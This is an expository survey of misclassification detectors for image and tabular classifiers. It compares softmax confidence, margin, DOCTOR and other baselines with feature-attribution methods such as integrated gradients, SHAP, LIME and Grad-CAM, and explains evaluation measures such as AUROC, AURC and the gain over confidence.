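# Attribution-based misclassification detectors for image and tabular classifiers

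## The task, the attributions and the measures of success

A misclassification detector is a rule, or a second model, that estimates whether a particular prediction of a trained classifier is wrong. It has to do this without the true answer, which isn't known when the prediction is made. A hospital that runs software on chest X-rays could use such a detector to send doubtful readings to a radiologist and let the others pass. The usual sign of error is a low confidence score, which is the score the classifier gives its own answer. Some detectors instead use feature attributions, which are numbers that measure how much each pixel of an image or each column of a table contributed to the classifier's output. Attributions may help if wrong answers tend to rest on odd evidence, such as a diagnosis of lung disease based on the corner of the X-ray. Every classifier already supplies a confidence score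 with almost no extra computation, so attributions are useful to the extent that they expose errors the score misses.

### Classifier and detector

For each input $x$, a classifier computes one raw score per class, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The prediction is the class with the largest $p_k$, and that largest value is the softmax probability. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The margin is the gap between the top two scores, which is 2 in logits in this example. For a yes/no decision, such as whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, the margin is the distance between the score and the threshold for "yes".

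A prediction with a softmax probability of 0.84 does not necessarily have an 84% chance of being right. In an example from Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a standard image network correctly labelled a bowl of ramen as a soup bowl with probability 50%, and wrongly labelled an octopus as an eel with probability 70%. A rule that flags low probabilities would have flagged the ramen first. Over many images, however, wrong predictions tend to have lower softmax probabilities than right ones, which is why Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the softmax probability as the baseline for judging other detectors in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

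*How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors* (Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues, 2025) defines a detector as a function that takes an input and the classifier's prediction and returns 1 (probably wrong) or 0. The detector usually does this by comparing a continuous score with a threshold. The simplest detector flags every prediction whose softmax probability falls below a chosen value. It is a confidence baseline, meaning a detector that uses only the classifier's outputs.

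A misclassification detector aims to identify inputs that the classifier gets wrong, which are not always unusual inputs. A classifier can label an unusual image correctly and an ordinary one incorrectly. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) criticise research that promises to detect a classifier's failures but tests whether a method can detect inputs from a different source. Similarly, an adversarial input, which someone has altered to cause a mistake, does not count as a misclassification if the classifier still classifies it correctly.

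### Who gets which data

A fair test of a detector needs three disjoint sets of labelled examples. The first is used to train the classifier, which is then frozen. The classifier makes predictions on the second set, and each prediction is marked right or wrong by comparing it with the true label. The detector is trained on these marks. The third set is used only to test the detector.

The detector needs data that the classifier was not trained on. A classifier fits its training examples closely, so it makes few errors on them and gives them inflated confidence. Johnsen and colleagues point out that, for this reason, even a detector whose only adjustable number is the threshold needs fresh data.

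Two studies from November 2026 applied attribution-based misclassification detectors to image classifiers. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from hospitals elsewhere.

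| Role of the data | CIFAR-10 photographs | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Train the classifier | 45,000 images | 76,491 images |
| Choose the best version of the classifier | 2,000 images | 13,795 images |
| Fit the detector | 2,000 images, in two sets of 1,000 | 3,080 patients |
| Set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate | 1,000 images | none |
| Test the detector | 10,000 images | 3,081 patients, plus 3,720 images from other hospitals |

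The X-ray study splits the data by patient, so that no person's images appear on both sides of a split. Otherwise a detector could do well by recognising patients from its training images.

These detectors have few errors to train on. Of the 1,000 photographs on which Gogulapati fitted the combined detectors, the classifier got only 76 wrong. That is enough to learn how to weight two or three scores. A detector that takes in a whole saliency map (an image's attributions laid out as a picture) has thousands of inputs and would have the same 76 errors to learn from.

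### Six ways to compute an attribution

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the common methods into one notation. In it, $f(x)$ is the output to explain, $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$, $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, and $x'$ is a reference input, a neutral stand-in such as an all-black image. Most methods use the logit of the predicted class as $f$. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the logit because the softmax probability of a class can rise when only the scores of the other classes fall.

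Their saliency map uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes when one pixel changes slightly:

$$\phi_i=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of the gradient and, for colour images, the largest such value across the colour channels. The gradient takes little compute, but it is zero wherever the function is flat, so it can miss inputs that affect the output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a one-variable function that rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays level. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although moving the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

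Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the reference input to the actual input:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second half, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplied by the distance of 2, this gives an attribution of 1, the whole of the change. (Integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property with the name completeness.)

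Leave-one-out dispenses with gradients. It masks one feature, runs the classifier again and records how far the score drops:

$$\phi_i=f(x)-f(x_{(i)})$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the input with feature $i$ set to a reference value. *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses this method to detect adversarial inputs, with the softmax probability of the predicted class as $f$. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) had earlier used a similar method, covering whole patches of an image.

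Masking features one at a time misses what they do jointly. SHAP values deal with this by averaging the effect of adding a feature over every order in which the features could arrive:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the classifier's output when only the features in $S$ keep their actual values and the rest take reference values. The exact sum needs $2^d$ evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond 20 features. KernelSHAP therefore estimates it from a sample of subsets. TreeSHAP computes the exact sum quickly for models built from decision trees, which are the usual choice for tabular data.

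LIME fits a simple model $g$, normally a linear one, to the classifier's outputs on many masked copies of the input, and reads the coefficients of $g$ as attributions:

$$\min_g\ \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Each mask $z$ produces a masked copy $x_z$. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated models. On images, LIME usually masks patches of similar pixels.

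Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter $k$ produces a feature map $A^k$, a coarse grid that records where in the image the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM adds up the maps of a late layer, weights each by its average influence on the class score, and keeps only the positive part:

$$L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k A^k\Big),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

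$Z$ is the number of cells in the grid, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The result is blurry because the grid is coarser than the image. In the convolutional network of Chapagai and colleagues, for example, a 10 by 10 grid covers an X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels.

The methods differ in what they require of the classifier.

| Method | Access to the classifier | Work for one input |
|---|---|---|
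| Gradient | Gradients | One backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300 gradient computations |
| Leave-one-out | Outputs only | One run per feature or patch |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs only | One run or more per sampled mask |
| TreeSHAP | The structure of the trees | One exact computation |
| LIME | Outputs only | One run per masked copy (1,000 in the X-ray study) |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and gradients of an inner layer | One backward pass, down to that layer |

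A user who sees only a classifier's output probabilities, as with a paid API, is limited to leave-one-out, KernelSHAP and LIME, which all require running the classifier many more times. A confidence baseline needs only the run that produced the prediction.

Attribution methods also give different results for the same prediction. For $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, with $(0,0)$ as the reference input, the gradient and leave-one-out each assign 1 to both features, while integrated gradients and SHAP assign one half to both. If the reference input becomes $(1,0)$, integrated gradients assign 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second. All of these values are correct, since each formula measures something slightly different. The differences are large on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations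 of the same prediction was below 0.5. A detector that works with one method may therefore fail with another, and a negative result for Grad-CAM does not rule out success with SHAP.

### Measuring a detector

The most common measure is the error-detection AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose a classifier makes three correct predictions, with confidences 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70, and two wrong ones, with confidences 0.80 and 0.60. There are six ways to pair a correct prediction with a wrong one, and the correct prediction has the higher confidence in every pair except 0.70 and 0.80. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.833. An uninformative score gets 0.5 on average and a perfect one gets 1. The AUROC depends only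 on the order of the scores, so a classifier whose confidences are all far too high can still have an excellent error-detection AUROC.

The error-detection AUROC is easily confused with the classifier's own AUROC, which measures how well the classifier separates, for example, sick patients from healthy ones. The two can move in opposite directions. Jaeger and colleagues warn that a method that damages the classifier may add easily spotted errors and so raise the error-detection AUROC.

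Precision is the share of flags that point to real errors, and recall (or detection rate) is the share of errors that the detector flags. Precision depends heavily on how rare errors are. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong predictions and 10% of correct ones. If 200 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, it raises 160 justified flags and 80 false alarms, for a precision of 67%. If only 20 are wrong, it raises 16 justified flags and 98 false alarms, and precision drops to 14%. AUROC is the same in both cases because it depends only on rates like the 80% and 10%, which are computed separately for wrong and correct predictions.

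The area under the precision-recall curve, with errors as the class to find, depends on how rare errors are. One way to compute it is to go through the predictions from least to most confident and average the precision at each error. In the example of five, precision is 1 at the first error and 2/3 at the second, which gives 0.833, by coincidence the same as the AUROC. With ten copies of each correct prediction, the AUROC remains 0.833 but the precision-recall area falls to 0.583. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the two measures also diverge on real data. On handwritten digits, where the classifier erred 1.7% of the time, the softmax probability had an AUROC of 97% and a precision-recall area of 48%. On a harder set of photographs with 21% errors, the AUROC was lower, at 87%, but the precision-recall area was higher, at 62%. A random detector's area equals the error rate, so the 48% on digits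 compares with 1.7% for random guessing.

A risk-coverage curve describes the decision to accept some predictions and refer the rest to a person. Coverage is the share accepted, starting from the most confident, and risk is the error rate among those accepted. The area under this curve, AURC, is the average risk as acceptance grows one prediction at a time:

$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}R_k$$

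where $R_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ most confident predictions. In the example, the successive risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their average is 0.197. Lower is better. With two errors among five predictions, no ordering can do better than 0.13. *Excess* AURC, a variant that *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) describes, subtracts this minimum and leaves 0.067.

AURC falls when the classifier improves, and researchers disagree about whether this is desirable. Jaeger and colleagues recommend it as the main measure for this reason, because the number of undetected errors is what matters in use. Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, prefer measures such as AUROC, since an ensemble of networks may have a lower AURC than a single network even when both detect errors equally well. The dispute matters much less for detectors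 that leave the classifier frozen. They all face the same errors, so either measure compares them fairly as long as they are tested on the same classifier.

Finally, one can fix the detection rate and measure the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct predictions that the detector flags. Papers commonly set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of errors, though Bernhardt and colleagues use 80%. In the example, catching both errors means flagging everything up to 0.80, including the correct prediction at 0.70, so the false-alarm rate is one in three. Papers often call the 95% version FPR95, which *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) lists among the standard measures. But if an author treats correct predictions as the positive class, FPR95 means the share of errors that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of correct predictions.

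### Gain over confidence

None of these measures, applied to an attribution detector by itself, tells anyone whether to build it. For that one needs the gain over confidence: the change in performance when attribution features join a confidence baseline. Chapagai and colleagues measure it with a pair of logistic models, which turn a weighted sum of scores into a probability:

$$s_0=\sigma(\beta_0+\beta_1 m+\beta_2 g),\qquad s_1=\sigma(\gamma_0+\gamma_1 m+\gamma_2 g+\gamma_3 E)$$

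Here $m$ is the size of the margin, $g$ measures how much the classifier's outputs differ between an X-ray and its mirror image, and $E$ measures how strongly the attributions concentrate on the chest. The two models use the same fitting and test data. The gain is the AUROC of $s_1$ minus the AUROC of $s_0$.

The five predictions show why a good score can produce no gain. A and B are two invented attribution scores, both higher when the prediction looks sounder. We add each to the confidence.

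| Prediction | Confidence | A | Confidence + A | B | Confidence + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.89 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.70 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| Wrong | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| AUROC | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 1.000 |

Score A is as good as confidence but adds nothing to it, because both put the same pair in the wrong order. Score B is much weaker alone, but it orders that pair correctly, so combining it with confidence gives a perfect ranking. More generally, attribution scores cannot improve on confidence if they have the same distribution for right and wrong predictions of equal confidence, however far above 0.5 they score alone.

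Beating the softmax probability outright is stronger evidence, but it can mislead too. Suppose a classifier's "dog" predictions at 0.8 are wrong far more often than its "cat" predictions at 0.8. The softmax probability ranks them equally. A detector trained on saliency maps could do better by learning to tell dog maps from cat maps and rating the dog predictions as more likely to be wrong. A confidence baseline that includes the predicted class, which the classifier already outputs, could do the same, so the detector might show no gain over that baseline.

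Adding a signal to a detector can lower its measured performance, even when the signal detects errors well alone. Gogulapati tested the distance between an image's internal representation in the network and the average representation for its predicted class. Alone, this distance had an error-detection AUROC of 0.822, far above chance. Adding it to a logistic model that used softmax probability and entropy (the spread of the probabilities over the classes) lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. This can happen because a model fitted to 76 errors may not learn to ignore a useless signal, and because logistic regression is fitted to estimate error probabilities well, not to produce the best ranking, which is what AUROC measures. The experiment covers one network, one training run and one set of images.

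With so few errors, small gains should also be reported with an interval. Chapagai and colleagues resample their patients at random 1,000 times and score both models on each sample, so that an unusually easy or hard sample affects both alike. If a study finds no gain, the upper end of the interval shows how large a gain is still compatible with the data.

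## How well softmax probability and margin already find errors

The softmax probability already reveals many errors by itself. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested it on ordinary classifiers of images and text, among other tasks.

| Task | Error rate of the classifier | Error-detection AUROC | Mean softmax probability of wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 86% |
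| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0% | 0.93 | 80% |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 0.82 | 74% |

In all four tasks, softmax probability detects errors far better than chance, and it needs no separate training. Its weakness is that errors can also have high probabilities. Misread digits averaged 86% (last column), so a person who saw only one of them would have little reason to doubt the classification. The detector works on digits only because correctly read ones usually score even higher.

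### Good rankings from bad probabilities

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with probability 0.8 are right. The expected calibration error, the usual measure of miscalibration, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt and colleagues use a simulation to show that a classifier can be badly calibrated and still rank its errors equally well. Each simulated prediction has its own chance $p$ of being right, spread evenly between 0 and 1. One model reports $p$ as its confidence. A second model makes the same predictions but reports $0.9+0.1p$, so its confidence never falls below 90% even though half its predictions are wrong. The calibration error is 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for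 the second. Both have the same error-detection AUROC, 0.82, because the second formula keeps the predictions in the same order. A user of the second model can flag the same predictions by moving the threshold, for instance from 0.5 to 0.95.

### When softmax probability, margin and entropy agree

With two classes, the softmax probability depends only on the margin $m=|z_1-z_2|$ between the logits:

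$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

This rises whenever $m$ rises. The gap between the two probabilities is $2p-1$, which rises with $p$. The entropy of the output is

$$H=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p),\qquad \frac{dH}{dp}=\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

In a two-class problem, the derivative is negative for every $p$ above one half, so entropy falls as $p$ rises. All these scores therefore rank any set of predictions in the same order and have the same AUROC and risk-coverage curve. It makes no difference which one a study uses as its confidence baseline.

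One of the two exceptions is rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, logit margins of 20 and 30 both give a softmax probability of exactly 1, so two predictions with different margins can have the same probability.

Softmax probability and margin can also rank predictions differently when the threshold for "yes" is not 0.5. Suppose a hospital flags every X-ray with at least a 0.2 probability of disease. An X-ray at 0.19 counts as healthy with a softmax probability of 0.81, but its margin, the distance from the threshold, is only 0.01. One at 0.60 counts as diseased with a softmax probability of 0.60 and a margin of 0.40. The first prediction therefore looks safer by softmax probability and the second by margin. If the classifier is well calibrated, the softmax ranking is correct, since the first prediction has an 81% chance of being right and the second has a 60% chance.

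With more than two classes, softmax probability and margin can disagree even without a special threshold. Suppose a seven-class classifier gives one image probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, with almost nothing for the other four classes, and gives a second image 0.45, 0.10 and 0.09 for each of the other five. The first image has the higher top probability, but the second has the larger margin, 0.35 compared with 0.01.

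| Score | First image | Second image | Safer prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.50 | 0.45 | First |
| Entropy (lower is safer) | 0.74 | 1.67 | First |
| Margin between probabilities | 0.01 | 0.35 | Second |
| Margin between logits | 0.02 | 1.50 | Second |
| Softmax probability at temperature 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.80 | Second |

The first image has two strong candidate classes, while the second has one weak favourite and no close competitor. Which prediction is more likely to be right depends on the classifier and the data. The last row of the table uses temperature scaling, a common remedy for miscalibration that divides all logits by a constant before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 is equivalent to squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one, which here reverses the order of the two images. Bernhardt and colleagues write that temperature scaling has no effect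 on failure detection, but this holds in general only for two classes.

On real images, the disagreements between the scores have little net effect on error detection. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested four convolutional networks on four image collections with between four and ten classes. The average AUROC was 0.876 for the softmax probability, with or without temperature scaling, 0.874 for the margin and 0.870 for entropy, but only 0.804 for the largest logit. Comparing attributions only with raw logits is therefore too easy a test.

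### Getting more out of the same outputs

The softmax probability ignores how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. DOCTOR, a detector that Granese and colleagues proposed in 2021, takes in all the class probabilities:

$$D(x)=\frac{1-g(x)}{g(x)},\qquad g(x)=\sum_k p_k(x)^2$$

$g$ is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the classifier's probabilities match, so $D$ is the odds of a mismatch. A high $D$ suggests an error. In the seven-class example, $D$ is 1.04 for the first image and 2.95 for the second, so it ranks the second as more likely to be an error, as the softmax probability does.

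DOCTOR treats every pair of classes alike. If a classifier often confuses cats with dogs but hardly ever cats with ships, then 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog should be more worrying than 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for ship. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, give each pair of classes a weight $d_{ij}$, which they learn from a set of predictions already marked right or wrong:

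$$s(x)=\sum_{i\neq j}d_{ij}\,p_i(x)\,p_j(x)$$

$$d_{ij}\propto\max\Big(0,\ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[p_ip_j\mid\text{wrong}]-(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[p_ip_j\mid\text{right}]\Big)$$

A pair gets a large weight if both classes tend to receive sizeable probabilities when the classifier is wrong, but not when it is right. The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two groups. With a weight of 1 for cat and dog and 0.1 for cat and ship, the scores in the example would be 0.48 and 0.048. If all weights are equal, the measure ranks predictions exactly as DOCTOR does. Fitting the weights takes a few hundred to a few thousand marked predictions.

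Dadalto and colleagues report the share of errors that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of correct predictions, so lower is better. They tuned the detectors by choosing a temperature and a small change to the input. ODIN, an earlier method, applies the same two adjustments to the softmax probability, so it is the fair comparison for the tuned versions. The figures below are percentages for networks with standard training.

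| Network and data | Softmax | ODIN | DOCTOR, tuned | Relative uncertainty, tuned | DOCTOR, untuned | Relative uncertainty, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 32.7 | 24.5 | 21.5 | 18.3 | 31.1 | 32.7 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 45.1 | 41.7 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 44.4 | 45.7 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 25.8 | 19.4 | 14.3 | 14.1 | 24.3 | 26.2 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 42.9 | 38.3 | 34.9 | 32.7 | 40.0 | 40.6 |

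Without tuning, relative uncertainty performs about as well as softmax probability on three of the four rows, and DOCTOR is better by one to three points. Most of the improvement comes from tuning. Tuned relative uncertainty beats ODIN by five to six points on three rows and by almost nothing on the other. The advantage also depends on how the classifier was trained. With one alternative training method, ODIN did best on both networks with CIFAR-10. All the detectors had similar AUROC, so the gains concern the errors that are hardest to catch at a low false-alarm rate.

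In a two-class problem with a threshold of 0.5, neither DOCTOR nor relative uncertainty can find errors better than $p$, the softmax probability of the predicted class. DOCTOR's $g$ becomes $p^2+(1-p)^2$ and relative uncertainty becomes a multiple of $p(1-p)$, so both rank predictions by confidence in the same order as $p$.

The softmax function discards the overall level of the logits, since adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, found that this level was lower on average for misclassified digits than for correctly classified ones. Their detector, Introspection-Net, is a network of three small layers that takes the logits and estimates whether the prediction is right.

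Aigrain and Detyniecki's digit classifier was 99.65% accurate, so it made very few natural errors. They created more by pasting black squares onto test images and keeping the ones the classifier then got wrong. On these errors, Introspection-Net raised the AUROC from 0.863 to 0.878 for digits and from 0.676 to 0.698 for CIFAR-10. Its gains were much larger on some adversarial inputs. For one attack on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.144 to 0.979, but the detector had trained on 700 examples of that attack. For another attack, the AUROC fell from 0.950 to 0.890, even though the detector had trained on examples of that one too.

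### Large comparisons

A new detector often beats the softmax probability in the paper that introduces it, but broader comparisons have been less favorable to new detectors. Jaeger and colleagues compared confidence scores from research fields that had each used their own tests, evaluating them all on a common range of failures. The plain softmax probability performed best overall.

Bernhardt and colleagues reached a similar result on medical images. They compared nine scores on six datasets: colon tissue, kidney cells, CT slices of organs, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. The scores included softmax probability, DOCTOR, ensembles of three networks, and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network ten times with random units switched off. They also tested TrustScore, which compares the distance to the nearest training example of another class with the distance to the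 nearest one of the predicted class, and ConfidNet, a second network that estimates the probability the classifier gives to the true class.

None of them consistently beat the softmax probability. Bernhardt and colleagues found the same result with two other network designs, where they repeated the comparison for the scores that needed little enough computation to rerun. TrustScore did well on some datasets but badly on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the network's internal representation separated the classes poorly. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the softmax probability still missed a large share of the errors on most datasets. None of the nine scores used attributions, so the study does not directly test attribution-based detectors.

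Newer studies mostly agree. Kalita and Singh cite a 2026 benchmark of medical images under realistic changes in the data, by Steinmetz and colleagues, in which no single score was best across settings. This result is less favorable to softmax probability than that of Jaeger and colleagues, but it does not identify a better replacement. Gogulapati built a detector that adds a distance measured inside the network to confidence. It ranked errors worse than confidence alone and needed more data. With 250 images to set its threshold, it could not guarantee an error rate below 5% among accepted predictions.

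Kalita and Singh tested whether predictions stay the same after small changes to the image, such as a two-degree rotation or slight blurring. Their consistency score combines how often the predicted class stays the same with how much the confidence changes. On the four convolutional networks, it had an average AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the softmax probability, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. A small change can flip a prediction only if the margin is small compared with the shift in the logits, so the score largely duplicates the margin. Among images with similar margins, the size of the shift predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515.

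Test-time augmentation worked better when it averaged the probabilities over altered copies of an input than when it measured how much they disagreed. On 14 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, averaging reached 0.939, against 0.920 for a single run. On another group of 13 networks, both reached 0.865. An attribution method that needs dozens of extra runs should at least beat averaging, which takes less computation.

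### Tables

There is less evidence for tabular data. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) presents SPROUT, a wrapper that computes several uncertainty measures for each prediction and uses a random forest to determine whether to reject it. The measures include one minus the softmax probability, entropy, and the share of the nearest training examples that the classifier puts in the same class. Others record whether additional classifiers trained on the same table agree with the first.

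Khokhar and colleagues trained the random forest on the results of nine classifiers on 26 datasets, mainly about network intrusions, faked biometric readings and failing hardware. They tested it on five other datasets and repeated this with five different splits. In the best case, a logistic regression misclassified 22.6% of a network traffic dataset, and SPROUT rejected 22.6% of its predictions, including every error. On another network dataset, SPROUT rejected about as many of a neural network's predictions as there were errors, but many of the rejected predictions were correct, and it missed some errors.

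These results compare a classifier with SPROUT to the same classifier without any detector. They do not show how many errors a threshold on the softmax probability would have caught at the same rejection rate, so they do not measure SPROUT's gain over such a threshold.

Khokhar and colleagues report how much the random forest relied on each measure, as weights that add up to one. The softmax probability got 0.027 and entropy 0.036, while the measures that use additional classifiers got 0.87 in total. Confidence may still be useful for tables despite its low weights. The softmax probability and entropy carry much the same information, so the weight for that information is split between them. The random forest also pools nine kinds of classifier, and a probability of 0.9 from one may be far less reliable than 0.9 from another. A threshold fitted to a single classifier avoids that problem. An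 additional classifier may also expose errors simply because it is more accurate than the first, in which case it would be better to use it instead.

### Confident errors

The errors that softmax probability and margin miss are mostly those the classifier makes with high confidence. Kalita and Singh looked separately at predictions with a softmax probability of at least 0.90. A typical run had about 600 of them, and 15 were wrong. The margin still had an AUROC of 0.773 within this group, so the classifier's outputs remain useful for finding errors there. The consistency score reached 0.692, and the share of small changes that left the prediction intact was uninformative, at 0.508.

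An attribution detector would have to improve on the margin within this group. Errors are so rare here that a detector that caught 80% of them and flagged 10% of correct predictions would raise almost five false alarms for each error it caught. A hospital might accept that rate, but a photo-sorting service probably would not.

Some of the softmax probability's weakness can be corrected without attributions. In the study's retinal scans, healthy eyes make up 47% of the training images and one disease only 8%, while the test set has equal numbers of each class. A classifier that has learned the training proportions will tend to be too confident in the common classes. Adjusting its outputs for the true proportions removes some of this overconfidence. The softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.778 on these scans, compared with 0.950 on the easiest collection of photographs. The margin leaves even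 more room for improvement on chest X-rays, where Chapagai and colleagues measured AUROCs of only 0.646 and 0.660 for findings that their two networks flagged at the training hospital.

Confidence fails most clearly on adversarial inputs. When Kalita and Singh altered images by at most 2 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel, softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.37 for telling clean images from attacked ones. This is below 0.5, so the attacked images tended to get higher confidence. The consistency score reached 0.83 on the same images, so evidence from outside the original output can help a great deal when an attack has corrupted that output. An attacker who knew about the consistency score could evade it, but the attack then succeeded much less often.

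## What an attribution contains that the output score does not

An attribution method uses only the input and the trained classifier, so its attributions contain no information that those two don't already contain. But a confidence baseline reduces the input to a few output scores, and attributions can recover some of the information this discards.

### Adding to the score but not to the input

Let $X$ be the input, $S$ the classifier's output score and $A$ the attributions, and let $W$ be 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. The conditional mutual information $I(W;A\mid S)$ is the average amount, in bits, by which the attributions reduce uncertainty about $W$ for someone who already has the score. For a frozen classifier,

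$$I(W;A\mid X)=0,\qquad 0\le I(W;A\mid S)\le I(W;X\mid S)$$

The equation on the left holds because the input determines the attributions. It also holds for LIME and KernelSHAP, which draw masks at random, because the draw does not depend on the true label. On the right, attributions can add information to the score, but never more than the input itself could add. They add information exactly when inputs with the same score have error rates that differ with their attributions.

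*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves a similar result for decisions. An ideal agent that knows how inputs, explanations and true answers are related, and always takes the best action, does equally well with or without the explanation, however bad each kind of mistake is. This is because the agent could compute the explanation from the input and the prediction. By the same argument, the classifier's prediction and softmax probability are also useless to an agent that has the full input, so the result doesn't count against attributions in particular.

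Real detectors are far from ideal because they have few errors to learn from. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message about an opponent's plans. In classical information theory, the message contains the full plans, but it is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Decrypting it creates usable information for a reader with limited computing power. Attributions might help a small detector in the same way, by putting evidence that is hard to extract from pixels into a simpler form, but this needs to be tested empirically.

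Guo and colleagues estimated the value of explanations on several tasks, and their results suggest that it varies a lot between them. For deciding on a biopsy from a chest X-ray, LIME and SHAP attributions alone were worth much less than the X-ray, and they added little to decisions inferred from radiologists' reports. For spotting fake hotel reviews, LIME heatmaps alone had 40–50% of the value of the text. These experiments concern the true answer, not the classifier's errors, and compare explanations with human decisions instead of the classifier's confidence.

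### The total repeats the score

Part of every complete attribution is a copy of the score. For integrated gradients this follows from adding up the changes in the score along the path from the reference input $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\sum_i\phi_i=\int_0^1\frac{d}{d\alpha}f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha=f(x)-f(x')$$

SHAP values come from adding the features one at a time and crediting each with the resulting change in the output. The intermediate outputs cancel, so these changes sum to the last output minus the first. This total is the same for every order, so averaging each feature's changes over all orders preserves it. Lundberg and Lee (2017) call this property local accuracy in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Their starting point is the classifier's average output over a dataset, not its output on a single reference input.

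Either way, the starting value is the same for all predictions of a given class, so the sum of the attributions ranks those predictions exactly as the score does. If $f$ is the logit of the predicted class, the sum equals that logit up to a constant, and Kalita and Singh found the logit to be a weaker error detector than the softmax probability. If $f$ is the gap between two logits, the sum equals the margin up to a constant.

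Only the distribution of attribution over the features can add information that the output score lacks. This includes how much positive and negative attributions cancel. Attributions of 3 and −1 have the same sum as attributions of 1 and 1, but their absolute values add up to 4 instead of 2.

Methods without completeness are not bound to the score in this way, but that doesn't make them more informative. For example, the gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, which is the same for every input and so can't help a detector distinguish correct predictions from errors.

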